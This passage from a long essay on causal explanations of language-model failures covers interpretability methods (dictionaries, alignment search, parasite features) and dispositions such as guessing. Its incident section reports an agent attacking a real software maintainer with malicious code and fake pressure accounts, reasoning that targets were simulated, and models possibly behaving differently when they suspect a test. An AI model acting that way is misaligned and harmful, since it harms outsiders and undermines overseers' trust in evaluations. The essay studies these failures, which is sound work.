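Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries by adding features from a larger one to a smaller one and checking whether the smaller one's reconstruction of the network's activations improved. Some features improved it, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. For example, the dictionary of 1,536 features has one for the phrase "make sure", and nothing in the dictionary of 768 resembles it. The smaller dictionary's squared error is 3.29 on inputs where that feature is active and 2.70 elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's is 2.52 and 2.23, a narrower gap. If the phrase "make sure" set off a failure, an investigator with the larger dictionary could identify a named feature as the cause, but with the smaller one, at least part of the cause would be in the error term *e*.

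Adding other features made the copy worse, because the smaller dictionary already had near-duplicates of them and the combined list counted the same information twice. The overlap is much like that between Martha's "hello" and her loud "hello", and Leask and colleagues used a similar remedy, swapping the near-duplicates instead of keeping both.

A larger dictionary can also split a feature. In earlier work that Leask and colleagues describe, one feature for base64 text became three, for letters, digits and encoded characters. A larger dictionary can also merge features. If every input is red, green or blue and is also a circle, square or triangle, a dictionary of six features has one for each colour and each shape, and two are active on any input. A dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, with only one active, and the penalty *S* favours this arrangement.

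Suppose the network fails on everything blue, and we show it a blue square. In the six-feature model, "blue" is a but-for cause and "square" is not a cause. In the nine-feature model, the cause is "blue square". If we show the network a blue circle, the cause in the nine-feature model is "blue circle". An engineer who looks at the two failures separately therefore finds two causes with the nine-feature model but only one with the six-feature model. Both lists of causes are accurate about what ablation would do.

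Absorption is a more serious problem. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found features that seem to represent a general property but don't activate on some inputs that have it, because a more specific feature has absorbed the general feature's direction. A feature for words that begin with S might not activate on "short" if the feature for "short" already represents the first letter. If a failure on "short" depended on its first letter, AC1 would rule out the general feature's activation as a cause without a counterfactual test, because the feature wasn't active.

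Leask and colleagues tested whether the features in a large dictionary are indivisible by training a second autoencoder on the dictionary's 49,152 feature directions. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words that start with a capital E. Another model, shown descriptions of the parts, picked the right original feature from five candidates 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the features of small dictionaries trained directly on the network.

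The second autoencoder explains only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the study covers two fairly small language models. The result still undermines the idea that a large enough dictionary would converge on what Leask and colleagues call canonical units, which are unique, complete and indivisible. They advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. This is reasonable advice for detecting or steering a behaviour, but it helps less when two people have each picked a sensible size and blame different features for the same answer.

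### Searching for a variable somebody has proposed

Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The investigator first writes down a small algorithm that might explain the network, then picks one of its variables and looks for a place in the network that could represent it.

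Their first example is a network with two hidden neurons that computes "*p* and *q*". It outputs "true" when the neurons sum to more than 1.8. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of *p* and *q*. When *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, the neurons are at −0.34 and 0.94. If the first neuron held *p*, setting it to 0.60, its value when both inputs are 1, should change the output to "true". But the sum is then only 1.54, so the output stays "false". If we instead rotate the pair of neurons back by 20 degrees, replace the first coordinate with its value when both inputs are 1, and undo the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the output is "true", as the algorithm predicts. The network therefore represents *p* along a direction that combines both neurons.

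In general, let *h*ᵇ be the layer's activations on the input under study (the base) and *h*ˢ those on another input (the source). The swap replaces *h*ᵇ with

*R*⁻¹( *P*₀*Rh*ᵇ + *P*₁*Rh*ˢ )

where *R* is a rotation, *P*₁ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and *P*₀ keeps the rest. Gradient descent adjusts *R*, and nothing else, until the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap as often as possible. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of all pairs of base *b* and source *s*, out of *N* inputs, on which the two agree:

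IIA = (1/*N*²) Σ [ network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap ]

The sum runs over all the pairs, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm first works out whether each pair matches. In the first layer of a 16-neuron network, the search learned a rotation that gave subspaces for these two variables with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.00. The best assignment of whole neurons that they found by brute force reached 0.60. In the third layer, even the learned rotation reached only 0.50, which is chance.

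A subspace can score perfectly for one variable and still represent something else. In a second task, the language model BERT had to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. The search found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for "the first word implies the second", as "taxi" implies "car". But a further search split that subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word (IIA up to 0.98), so it stored the two words rather than a judgement about how they relate. The same check failed to split the variable in the matching task, so the network does seem to store the relation there.

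The score also depends on where in the network one searches, as the example network shows. Suppose the proposed algorithm has one variable *V*, "the trigger is present", and predicts failure exactly when *V* = 1. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the two neurons into (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/√2 and (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/√2. The second is always 0, so we assign *V* to the first. There are two inputs, so there are four pairs.

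If we make the swap before the backup unit reads the neurons, one of the four pairs doesn't match, so the IIA is 0.75. In that pair, the trigger is present in the base and absent in the source. The swap sets the neurons to 0, the backup switches on, and the network fails, although the algorithm predicts that it won't. If we make the swap after the backup has computed its value, the backup stays at 0 in that pair, all four pairs match, and the IIA is 1. The later swap has the same effect as freezing *B* in the modified Halpern–Pearl test, but the investigator doesn't need to know that *B* exists. Two of the four pairs use the same input as base and source, so they match under any swap, and even an IIA of 0.75 is weaker evidence than it seems.

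### How many explanations fit one small network?

A high IIA shows that an algorithm fits, but other algorithms may fit equally well. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds, more generally, that even if two causal models agree under every matched intervention, that alone does not settle where in the network a variable is.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for a computer to check every possibility. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and then applied the two usual strategies.

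The circuit-first strategy looks for a part of the network that does the task alone and then interprets it. Of all the subnetworks, 85 made no errors when run as if the rest of the network did not exist. On average, the neurons in each could be read as logic gates (AND, OR and so on) in 535.8 ways consistent with the activations on the test data, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. The algorithm-first strategy starts from a formula for XOR and looks for neurons that match its intermediate steps. Only two formulas were tried, and both fitted with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, in 159 different placements altogether.

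As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The counts of explanations are too low because the search skipped the denser circuits. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

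Probably far fewer of these explanations would lead to different verdicts about an actual cause than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues give examples from another XOR network. In one formula, the step "*A* or *B*" can be placed in either of two first-layer neurons. They count the two placements as incompatible, because the step can't be in two places. But both placements have perfect IIA, so on an input with *A* = 1 and *B* = 0, replacing either neuron's value with its value on an input of two zeros changes the output from 1 to 0. Each neuron is then a but-for cause, like the lightning and the match when the fire needs both. In a causal model with both neurons as variables, the two verdicts are consistent.

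Some of the competing interpretations also differ only in cases that no input can produce. In one circuit, two first-layer neurons stand for "not both inputs are 1" and "neither input is 1". A later neuron that reads them can be interpreted as computing "either of these" or "the first of these". The two interpretations agree on every input, because whenever neither input is 1, it is also true that not both are. They would differ only if an experimenter switched the "neither" neuron on and the "not both" neuron off. This is possible, but the neurons' labels would then contradict each other.

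Real disagreements remain, particularly over which parts of a network to include, and having so many defensible choices is a problem in practice. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven analytic choices at once, examines the effect on an explanation that a company files with a regulator, and concludes that evidence about circuits is not robust to these changes.

Méloux and colleagues themselves consider that uniqueness may not matter. If an explanation predicts what a network will do and lets people control it, the existence of a second explanation that does so equally well is no objection. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities and give the same predictions. This argument works less well when someone has to explain a particular failure, because a repair aimed at one circuit may leave another circuit that is sufficient for the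 same failure.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an explanation without having to choose what that explanation is. Their test alters parts of a network that seem not to matter for the task and checks whether the altered version resembles the original more than it resembles the other network. On the task of deciding who received something, scores averaged 0.73 between Pythia models, 0.92 between GPT-2 models, and 0.13 across the two families. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families solve the task differently. However, the test has to start from a judgement about which parts don't matter, and Méloux and colleagues found that this judgement is not unique.

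### Which maps to allow

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the search may use any reversible map instead of only rotations. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves the task, under four assumptions: the possible inputs are countable, each layer keeps all the information about the input, each layer has at least one state that leads to each output, and the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in order. So without limits on the map, finding that a network implements an algorithm shows only that the network gets the right answers.

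In experiments on the matching task, non-linear maps reached an IIA above 0.8 in a network with random weights. On the task of working out who received something, they reached 1.0 in randomly initialised language models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest of these models began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but a sufficiently complex map aligned it with the algorithm almost perfectly from the start. Because such a map in effect does the task itself, a causal model built on it could identify a variable as the cause of an answer that the network cannot produce on its own.

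In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but deny that it is a disaster. They allow that any map which gives full control over a network shows that the network implements the algorithm. In their view, though, implementation is a minimal notion and does not make the algorithm a good explanation. People want to predict what a system will do on untried inputs, and a contrived map usually can't help them. One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this, since the non-linear map failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in another currency.

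Restricting the maps therefore makes a high score somewhat informative again, and a test on new inputs checks whether the restriction was a good one. But Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so part of the score came from the map.

A year later Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed how a linear map can mislead. Suppose a language model correctly continues "The man next to the counter" with "is", and we add a neuron *g* that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. Nothing else in the model uses this neuron. The model also has a direction *s* that pushes the verb towards the plural and is 0 for any singular subject. We define two coordinates, *y* = (*g* + *s*)/√2 and *z* = (*g* − *s*)/√2. If we copy the value of *y* from "The woman next to the counter" into the sentence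 about the man and leave *z* alone, *g* becomes 0 and *s* becomes 1, which pushes the model towards "are".

An investigator who tests the hypothesis "feminine subjects take plural verbs" finds that *y* behaves exactly as the hypothesis requires. The variable *y* is a cause of "is" in this model, since another of its values gives "are", but calling it gender is a mistake. With this invented rule, anyone can find the mistake by running the sentence about the woman, where the model also produces "is".

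A proposed algorithm may give right answers without being the one the network uses. For two-digit addition, a natural hypothesis is that the network stores whether to carry a one. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B. *Parasite Features* reports that a slightly more flexible linear map found it, in the sense that swapping its value between inputs changed the tens digit as predicted. But deleting the two dimensions the map used lowered accuracy on additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. The network apparently adds without those two dimensions. The paper notes that other components might have compensated for the deletion, a common problem with ablating one thing at a time.

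This continues an earlier exchange. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) described swaps that combine a direction that distinguishes inputs but doesn't affect the output with a dormant direction that affects the output but normally stays the same. They called the result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that a network's real representation of something may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using such a direction isn't proof of an illusion. They also argued that an explanation found this way can still be useful for prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues think the debate goes away once people state what purpose an explanation should serve. That seems right for control, since anyone who wants to change the verb can use *y*. But explaining why the model wrote "is" requires a direction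 whose normal variation makes a difference to the verb, so the objection of Makelov and colleagues still has force in that case.

In Halpern and Pearl's terms, the condition limits the values a variable may take. The state with *g* = 0 and *s* = 1 does not occur for either sentence, and a normality ordering could exclude it as a witness. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* is about such unnatural states. Excluding them does not rule out every parasite, however, because *s* = 1 is normal for sentences with plural subjects, and a swap may put the network in a state that often occurs for other reasons.

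### Features for known and unknown names

The most direct feature-level evidence on confident false answers concerns whether a model recognises a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models and found some features active on the names of entities the model knows facts about, and others active on names it doesn't know. The same features distinguished known from unknown sports players, films, songs and cities. Adding the "unknown" direction to the chat model's activations made it decline questions about famous entities, and adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about obscure ones it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before chat training, so chat training had apparently put an existing distinction to a new use.

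Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the MLP blocks' outputs instead of reconstructing its own input. In conversation, features for "can't answer" are active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers. For the made-up name Michael Batkin, those features stay active and the model declines. When the researchers activated the "known" features for Batkin, the model claimed that he plays chess.

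They also examined a false answer that arose without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. In their account, the name was familiar enough to switch off the default, although the model could not recall a particular paper.

A small causal model makes the account definite. Let *K* be 1 if the name activates the "known" features, *D* be 1 if the model can recall the fact, and *R* be 1 if the "can't answer" features are active. Then

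*R* = 1 − *K*

*F* = 1 if *R* = 0 and *D* = 0; otherwise *F* = 0

In the Karpathy case *K* = 1 and *D* = 0, so *R* = 0 and the model gives a false answer. Changing any one of these values prevents the false answer, so *K* = 1, *R* = 0 and *D* = 0 are all but-for causes, under every version of the definition. A search that ablates the features active on the prompt would find only *K* = 1. It would miss *R* = 0 because that feature is inactive, and Anthropic's researchers say their method handles inactive features badly. It would miss *D* = 0 because the model lacks a memory, and ablation can't add one.

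The interventions on Batkin and on Gemma's obscure names show that a "known" feature can cause a false answer. They don't show how many ordinary false answers start that way. For the Karpathy answer, the matching experiment would be to lower *K* on the same prompt and see whether the model says it doesn't know. Making a model decline a question about a famous person is weaker evidence, because the model might have answered correctly. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

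## Whole-model dispositions as variables

Many explanations of a language model's failures cite a disposition, a standing tendency of the whole model to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, rather than neurons or features. People say that the model gave a false date because it tends to guess, agreed with a mistaken user because it tends to flatter, or broke the rules of a task because it tends to cheat. A model can tend to guess even while it answers a question it knows, just as a glass is fragile even while it sits on a shelf.

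In the example network, *D* = 1 stood for the disposition to fail on the trigger, and it was a but-for cause of the failure. That verdict was easy to reach because the equation *F* = min(*D*, *U*) does not specify what *D* is. To use such a variable, an investigator has to know how to measure it and what changing it would mean.

### Measuring a tendency to guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a hallucination rate that comes close to measuring guessing. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions on a broad range of topics. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In late October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported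 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Ignorance doesn't explain the high rates, since Astra had the second-best accuracy of any model on the same test. But the rate is an imperfect measure of a disposition. Each model's rate covers only the questions that model got wrong or declined, so two models that are equally likely to guess can have different rates. The firm also reports each rate at a particular effort setting, so the tendency strictly belongs to the model at that setting. And a wrong answer may not be a guess, because the model may have learned a false date from its training text.

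Researchers measure both flattery and cheating by counting instances. Gao and colleagues, for example, counted how often models abandoned correct answers when challenged.

### Why training might produce it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace guessing to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and they prove that this leads to false statements even if the text contains none. Their proof turns the model into a judge that calls a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They test the judge on a mixture, half valid statements and half random errors. Then

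error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's rate of mistakes) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is small if the model's probabilities are well calibrated. There are 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, so |*V*|/|*E*| is small too. For a birthday that never appeared in the text, the judge can do no better than chance, and the bound on the error rate comes close to 1. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

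Developers then train the model further, and could teach it to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, and the tenth may score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains falsehoods.

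They propose that each question state a confidence target *t*. A wrong answer then costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 1 point at *t* = 0.5 and 9 points at *t* = 0.9. With probability *p* of being right, an answer has the expected score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* > *t*. They want such penalties inside the mainstream tests, because they think a few separate tests of hallucination will be outweighed. In the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, avoiding wrong guesses counts for 5% of the total.

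This is a convincing explanation of a type of failure, the tendency of models in general to guess. It explains the behavior of any one model less well, because every developer had access to the same benchmarks, yet the measured rates run from 4% to 59%. Kalai and colleagues offer a proof and a survey of tests, but they did not train a model under different grading to see whether it would decline a question that it otherwise gets wrong. That experiment would connect the grading to a particular answer.

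### The dormitive virtue

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to put people to sleep. The examiners applaud. Philosophers have used the joke ever since against explanations by disposition. Applied to a confident false answer, the objection runs:

1. A cause must be distinct from its effect, so that either could occur without the other.
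2. To be disposed to guess is simply to guess whenever one doesn't know the answer.
3. On this occasion, the model didn't know the answer.
4. So the disposition guaranteed the guess by definition, and it can't have caused it.

The demand for distinctness is hard to reject, since Halpern and Hitchcock also rule out logically related variables in causal models. But it applies to causes and effects, not to their descriptions. Donald Davidson pointed out that "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivially true, and that the cause is still a cause. If "dormitive virtue" refers to some chemical property of opium, that property can put people to sleep even if its name is uninformative.

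The claim that a disposition is nothing more than its regular display is weaker. A fragile glass packed in foam is still fragile even though it doesn't break when dropped, which philosophers call masking. Tendencies are tied even more loosely to their display. Astra declined to answer 41% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, so its tendency to guess doesn't logically imply a guess on any one of them.

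Even the joke explanation has some content because it rules out other explanations, such as that the patient fell asleep from exhaustion. Similarly, saying that a model guessed a false date rules out that it learned the date from its training text. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. If the model had learned a false date from the text, it would probably have given the same one each time.

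### Does the basis leave the disposition anything to do?

A different objection allows that a disposition is distinct from the behaviour and argues that something else does the causing. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson made it in "Three Theses about Dispositions" (1982):

1. Every disposition has a causal basis, some other property that produces the behaviour when the conditions arise. For a fragile glass, this is the way its molecules are bonded.
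2. The disposition is not identical to its basis.
3. The basis, together with the circumstances, is enough to bring about the behaviour.
4. If so, no other property of the object has any causal work left to do, leaving aside overdetermination.
5. So the disposition is causally impotent.

A neural network's dispositions clearly have a basis, because the weights and the input fix the computation, apart from any random draw of the next word.

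The main argument for distinguishing a disposition from its basis is that different bases can give the same disposition, as two glasses can be fragile because of different kinds of bonding. The example network fails if *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *B* is at least 1. Consider a second network that is identical except that the total must be at least 2. With the trigger present, both neurons are at 1 in both networks, so both networks fail, and *D* = 1 in each. But setting either neuron to 0 in the second network lowers the total to 1 and prevents the failure, so each neuron is a but-for cause there, while neither is in the original network. The two networks therefore have the same disposition, but their failures have different causes at the level of neurons.

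Philosophers such as David Armstrong reply that a disposition is identical to its basis. If the fragility of a glass is its bonding, then the fragility causes whatever the bonding causes. But on this view, "the tendency to guess" names one physical property in Astra and possibly another in Opus 5.5, so a claim that both models gave false answers from the same cause would be wrong, or would at least need a different reading.

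Jennifer McKitrick accepts that dispositions are distinct from their causal bases but denies that they are causally impotent. In "Are Dispositions Causally Relevant?" (2005), she reviews the criteria philosophers have proposed for causal relevance, including explanatory power, counterfactual dependence and independence from the effect. She concludes that dispositions are causally relevant on the most plausible accounts.

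The Halpern–Pearl definition favours her side of the argument. It contains no rule that a sufficient cause uses up the causal work, which is why the machine's total and the pair of votes could both be causes in the voting example. This reply depends on accepting the definition, however, and somebody who thinks of causing as a kind of pushing will not be moved by it. (Putting a disposition and its basis into one model brings problems of its own, which belong with models that mix levels.)

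### Definitions that escape, and ways to intervene

Whether the dormitive objection succeeds depends on how the investigator defines *D*.

| What *D* stands for | Does *D* settle *F* by definition? | What changing *D* would involve |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails on this very prompt | yes | changing *F* itself |
| The model fails whenever the trigger is present | yes, if the trigger is present | any change that ends the failures |
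| The share of other questions on which the model guesses | no | changing whatever produces the guesses |
| The confidence above which the model answers | no | retraining or steering that moves this threshold |
| The weights or activations responsible | no | editing them |

The version of *D* in the example network is in the second row, so the objection applies to the claim that it is a but-for cause. The objection doesn't apply to a measured rate on *other* questions, since a model could guess on all of those and decline this one. But that rate doesn't cause the answer to this question. Both are effects of the same weights, as a barometer's reading and a storm are both effects of air pressure, so the rate is only evidence about a cause.

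A confidence threshold is a better variable. Let τ be the confidence above which the model answers, *c* its confidence in its best answer, and *W* = 1 if that answer is wrong. The model gives a false answer (*F* = 1) if *c* > τ and *W* = 1, and otherwise *F* = 0. Suppose a model with τ = 0 gives a false date with *c* = 0.3. Setting τ to 0.5 makes it decline, so its low threshold is a but-for cause of the false answer. Now suppose it gives another false date with *c* = 0.95, and that τ can be only 0, 0.5 or 0.9. No available threshold prevents the answer, so under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition τ = 0 is neither a cause nor part of one. The 2005 definition still counts it as a cause, because it allows *c* to be lowered to 0.3 first. Since the threshold causes some false answers and not others, it can't be a mere restatement of them. It also explains correct answers given on thin evidence.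 Philosophers who defend dispositions often argue that one that accounts for many different behaviours is more valuable than a dormitive virtue. However, a real model may have no single threshold, and Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models behave as if they had one.

Retraining a model to decline more often is not a clean intervention on *D*, because it changes many weights and may also change what the model can recall. A careful experimenter would check that the retrained model still gives the right answers it gave before. Steering, which adds a direction to the activations, as Ferrando and colleagues did, is narrower. Scaling a few neurons is also narrower, and scaling the H-Neurons affected four kinds of compliance at once, which is some evidence that these share a basis. But both methods set activations, and calling an activation the disposition assumes that a disposition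 is identical to its basis, which Prior, Pargetter and Jackson reject.

Swapping the model is the crudest way to intervene on its tendency to guess. If the rates for Astra and Gemini 4 Argon held on one common set of 100 questions that neither answers correctly, Astra would give 59 false answers and Argon 4, so Argon would decline at least 55 of the questions that Astra got wrong. The choice of model is a but-for cause of Astra's false answers to those questions. The swap can't show that the tendency to guess was the relevant difference, because everything else about the model changed too. Adding "answer only if you are sure" to the prompt changes the input rather than the disposition, because the disposition includes how the model responds to such inputs.

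### Replaying an incident

Investigators in Britain have tried to explain a real incident in these terms. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of AI agents. According to its *Incident Report*, it ran one challenge 122 times across seven models. The agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. They had access to the real internet, and the developers' misuse filters were switched off. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also records. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

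AISI's first explanation combined a disposition with circumstances. The agent was persistent, the task was hard, nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone, and it had open internet access. In some runs a faulty prompt had also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Several of these factors could be actual causes at once.

In October, UK AISI presented a follow-up in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues describe it in detail in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). During the attack, Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so the obvious hypothesis was that it attacked them because it took them for simulated characters in the exercise.

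To test this, the investigators summarized the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, as an agent's software does when a long transcript no longer fits in the model's memory. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another model simulating the outside world so that nobody could be harmed. They ran this 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. Separately, they asked the model whether attacking would be in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

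With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and harmful. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. When the investigators added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

So at that point in the run, the missing information about the maintainer was not a but-for cause of the attack. The missing prohibition looks much more like one, since adding it stopped the attack in 22 of 25 replays. Someone who measured Mythos 5's caution by asking it questions would have rated it much higher than someone who watched it work. This gap appeared in six of the seven models in the main comparison, though for some of them it nearly vanished when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

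Järviniemi and colleagues propose that the model has a disposition to "motivated reasoning", in which it favours conclusions that let it carry on with its task. They collected 15 kinds of invalid argument from the models' answers, such as inferring that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers use such files too. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 produced more of them than any other model tested. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as a replay went on. If this hypothesis is right, the false belief may be an effect of the tendency that produced the attack, rather than the attack's cause. The hypothesis is less open than "it tends to attack outsiders" to Molière's objection that a disposition merely renames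 the behaviour it is meant to explain, because it also accounts for the invalid arguments and why they all favour the same conclusion.

But the replays changed the information and left the model's disposition as it was, so they support a standing tendency only by ruling out other explanations, and some remain. The summary already described an attack under way, so the replays test whether the model would continue and give little evidence about why it began. The investigators had also removed misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" from the summary before adding anything, so even the replays without clarifications differ from the original run. Each replay also used fresh random draws. A result of 25 out of 25 makes luck an unlikely explanation for the continuation, but the same model took no such action in 34 of the original 43 runs. The disposition could still be a cause, since a cause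 need not produce its effect every time, but circumstances or chance must have mattered too.

The investigators varied the disposition by swapping the model in two tests. In replays from the same kind of summary, Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. In a broader test with 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1%, and Opus 5.5 in none. When Mythos 5 did not try, it usually cited a practical obstacle in its written reasoning, such as failing to get an account, so 60% may understate its readiness.

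Newer Anthropic models might have a weaker disposition, or they might recognise the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, while the newer models raised it much more often. If a model refrains because it suspects a test, its disposition may be masked, like the fragility of a glass packed in foam. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. GPT-6 Astra poses a related problem because it said in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

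Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning towards whatever conclusion helps to finish the task, much as Kalai and colleagues suspect that grading favoured guesses. They call their evidence indirect because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model. Testing this would require a second Mythos 5, trained the same way but without the reward for such reasoning. It would have to be restarted from the same summary and not recognise the test.

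## When verdicts at two levels really conflict

Suppose one investigator blames a confident false answer on a feature, and another blames the neurons that make up that feature. They may be describing the same cause in different words, or one of them may be using a causal model that wrongly predicts the effects of some interventions. The verdicts may also conflict even though both models are accurate. Telling these cases apart requires comparing causal models that have different variables.

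### Intervening first or mapping first

An abstraction map is a function τ that turns each state of a detailed causal model into a state of a coarser one. To check whether the coarse model is faithful, one compares two routes. On one route, the investigator intervenes on the detailed model, lets it run, and maps the resulting state upwards. On the other, the investigator maps the intervention itself upwards, applies it to the coarse model and lets that run. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, call the coarse model an abstraction of the detailed one if both routes always end in the same state:

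τ(*M*(*u*, *X* ← *x*)) = *M*′(τ′(*u*), ω(*X* ← *x*))

Here *M*(*u*, *X* ← *x*) is the state that the detailed model reaches in context *u* after the intervention, and *M*′ is the coarse model. The function τ′ translates contexts and ω translates interventions.

An earlier definition let the modeller choose ω separately from τ. Beckers and Halpern show that this is too permissive. A model in which *X*₁ causes *X*₂ and a model in which the two are unrelated can each count as an abstraction of the other, because the modeller may pair "set *X*₁" in one with "set both" in the other. In Beckers and Halpern's definition, τ determines ω. One applies τ to every detailed state in which *X* = *x*. If the results are exactly the coarse states that agree with some coarse intervention, that intervention is the counterpart of *X* ← *x*. Otherwise *X* ← *x* has no counterpart. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in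 *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, see no consensus on which of the various definitions suits which situation.

In the example network, the map from the neuron model to the sum model adds up the two neurons and leaves *B* and *F* alone:

τ(*h*₁, *h*₂, *B*, *F*) = (*h*₁ + *h*₂, *B*, *F*)

With the trigger present, the two routes compare as follows.

| Intervention on the neuron model | Resulting (*h*₁, *h*₂, *B*, *F*) | Mapped to (*f*, *B*, *F*) | Counterpart in the sum model | Its result |
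|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 1) | none | (2, 0, 1) |
| *h*₁ ← 0, *h*₂ ← 1 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | *f* ← 1 | (1, 0, 1) |
| *h*₁ ← 0, *h*₂ ← 0 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | *f* ← 0 | (0, 1, 1) |
| *h*₁ ← 0, *h*₂ ← 0, *B* ← 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | *f* ← 0, *B* ← 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

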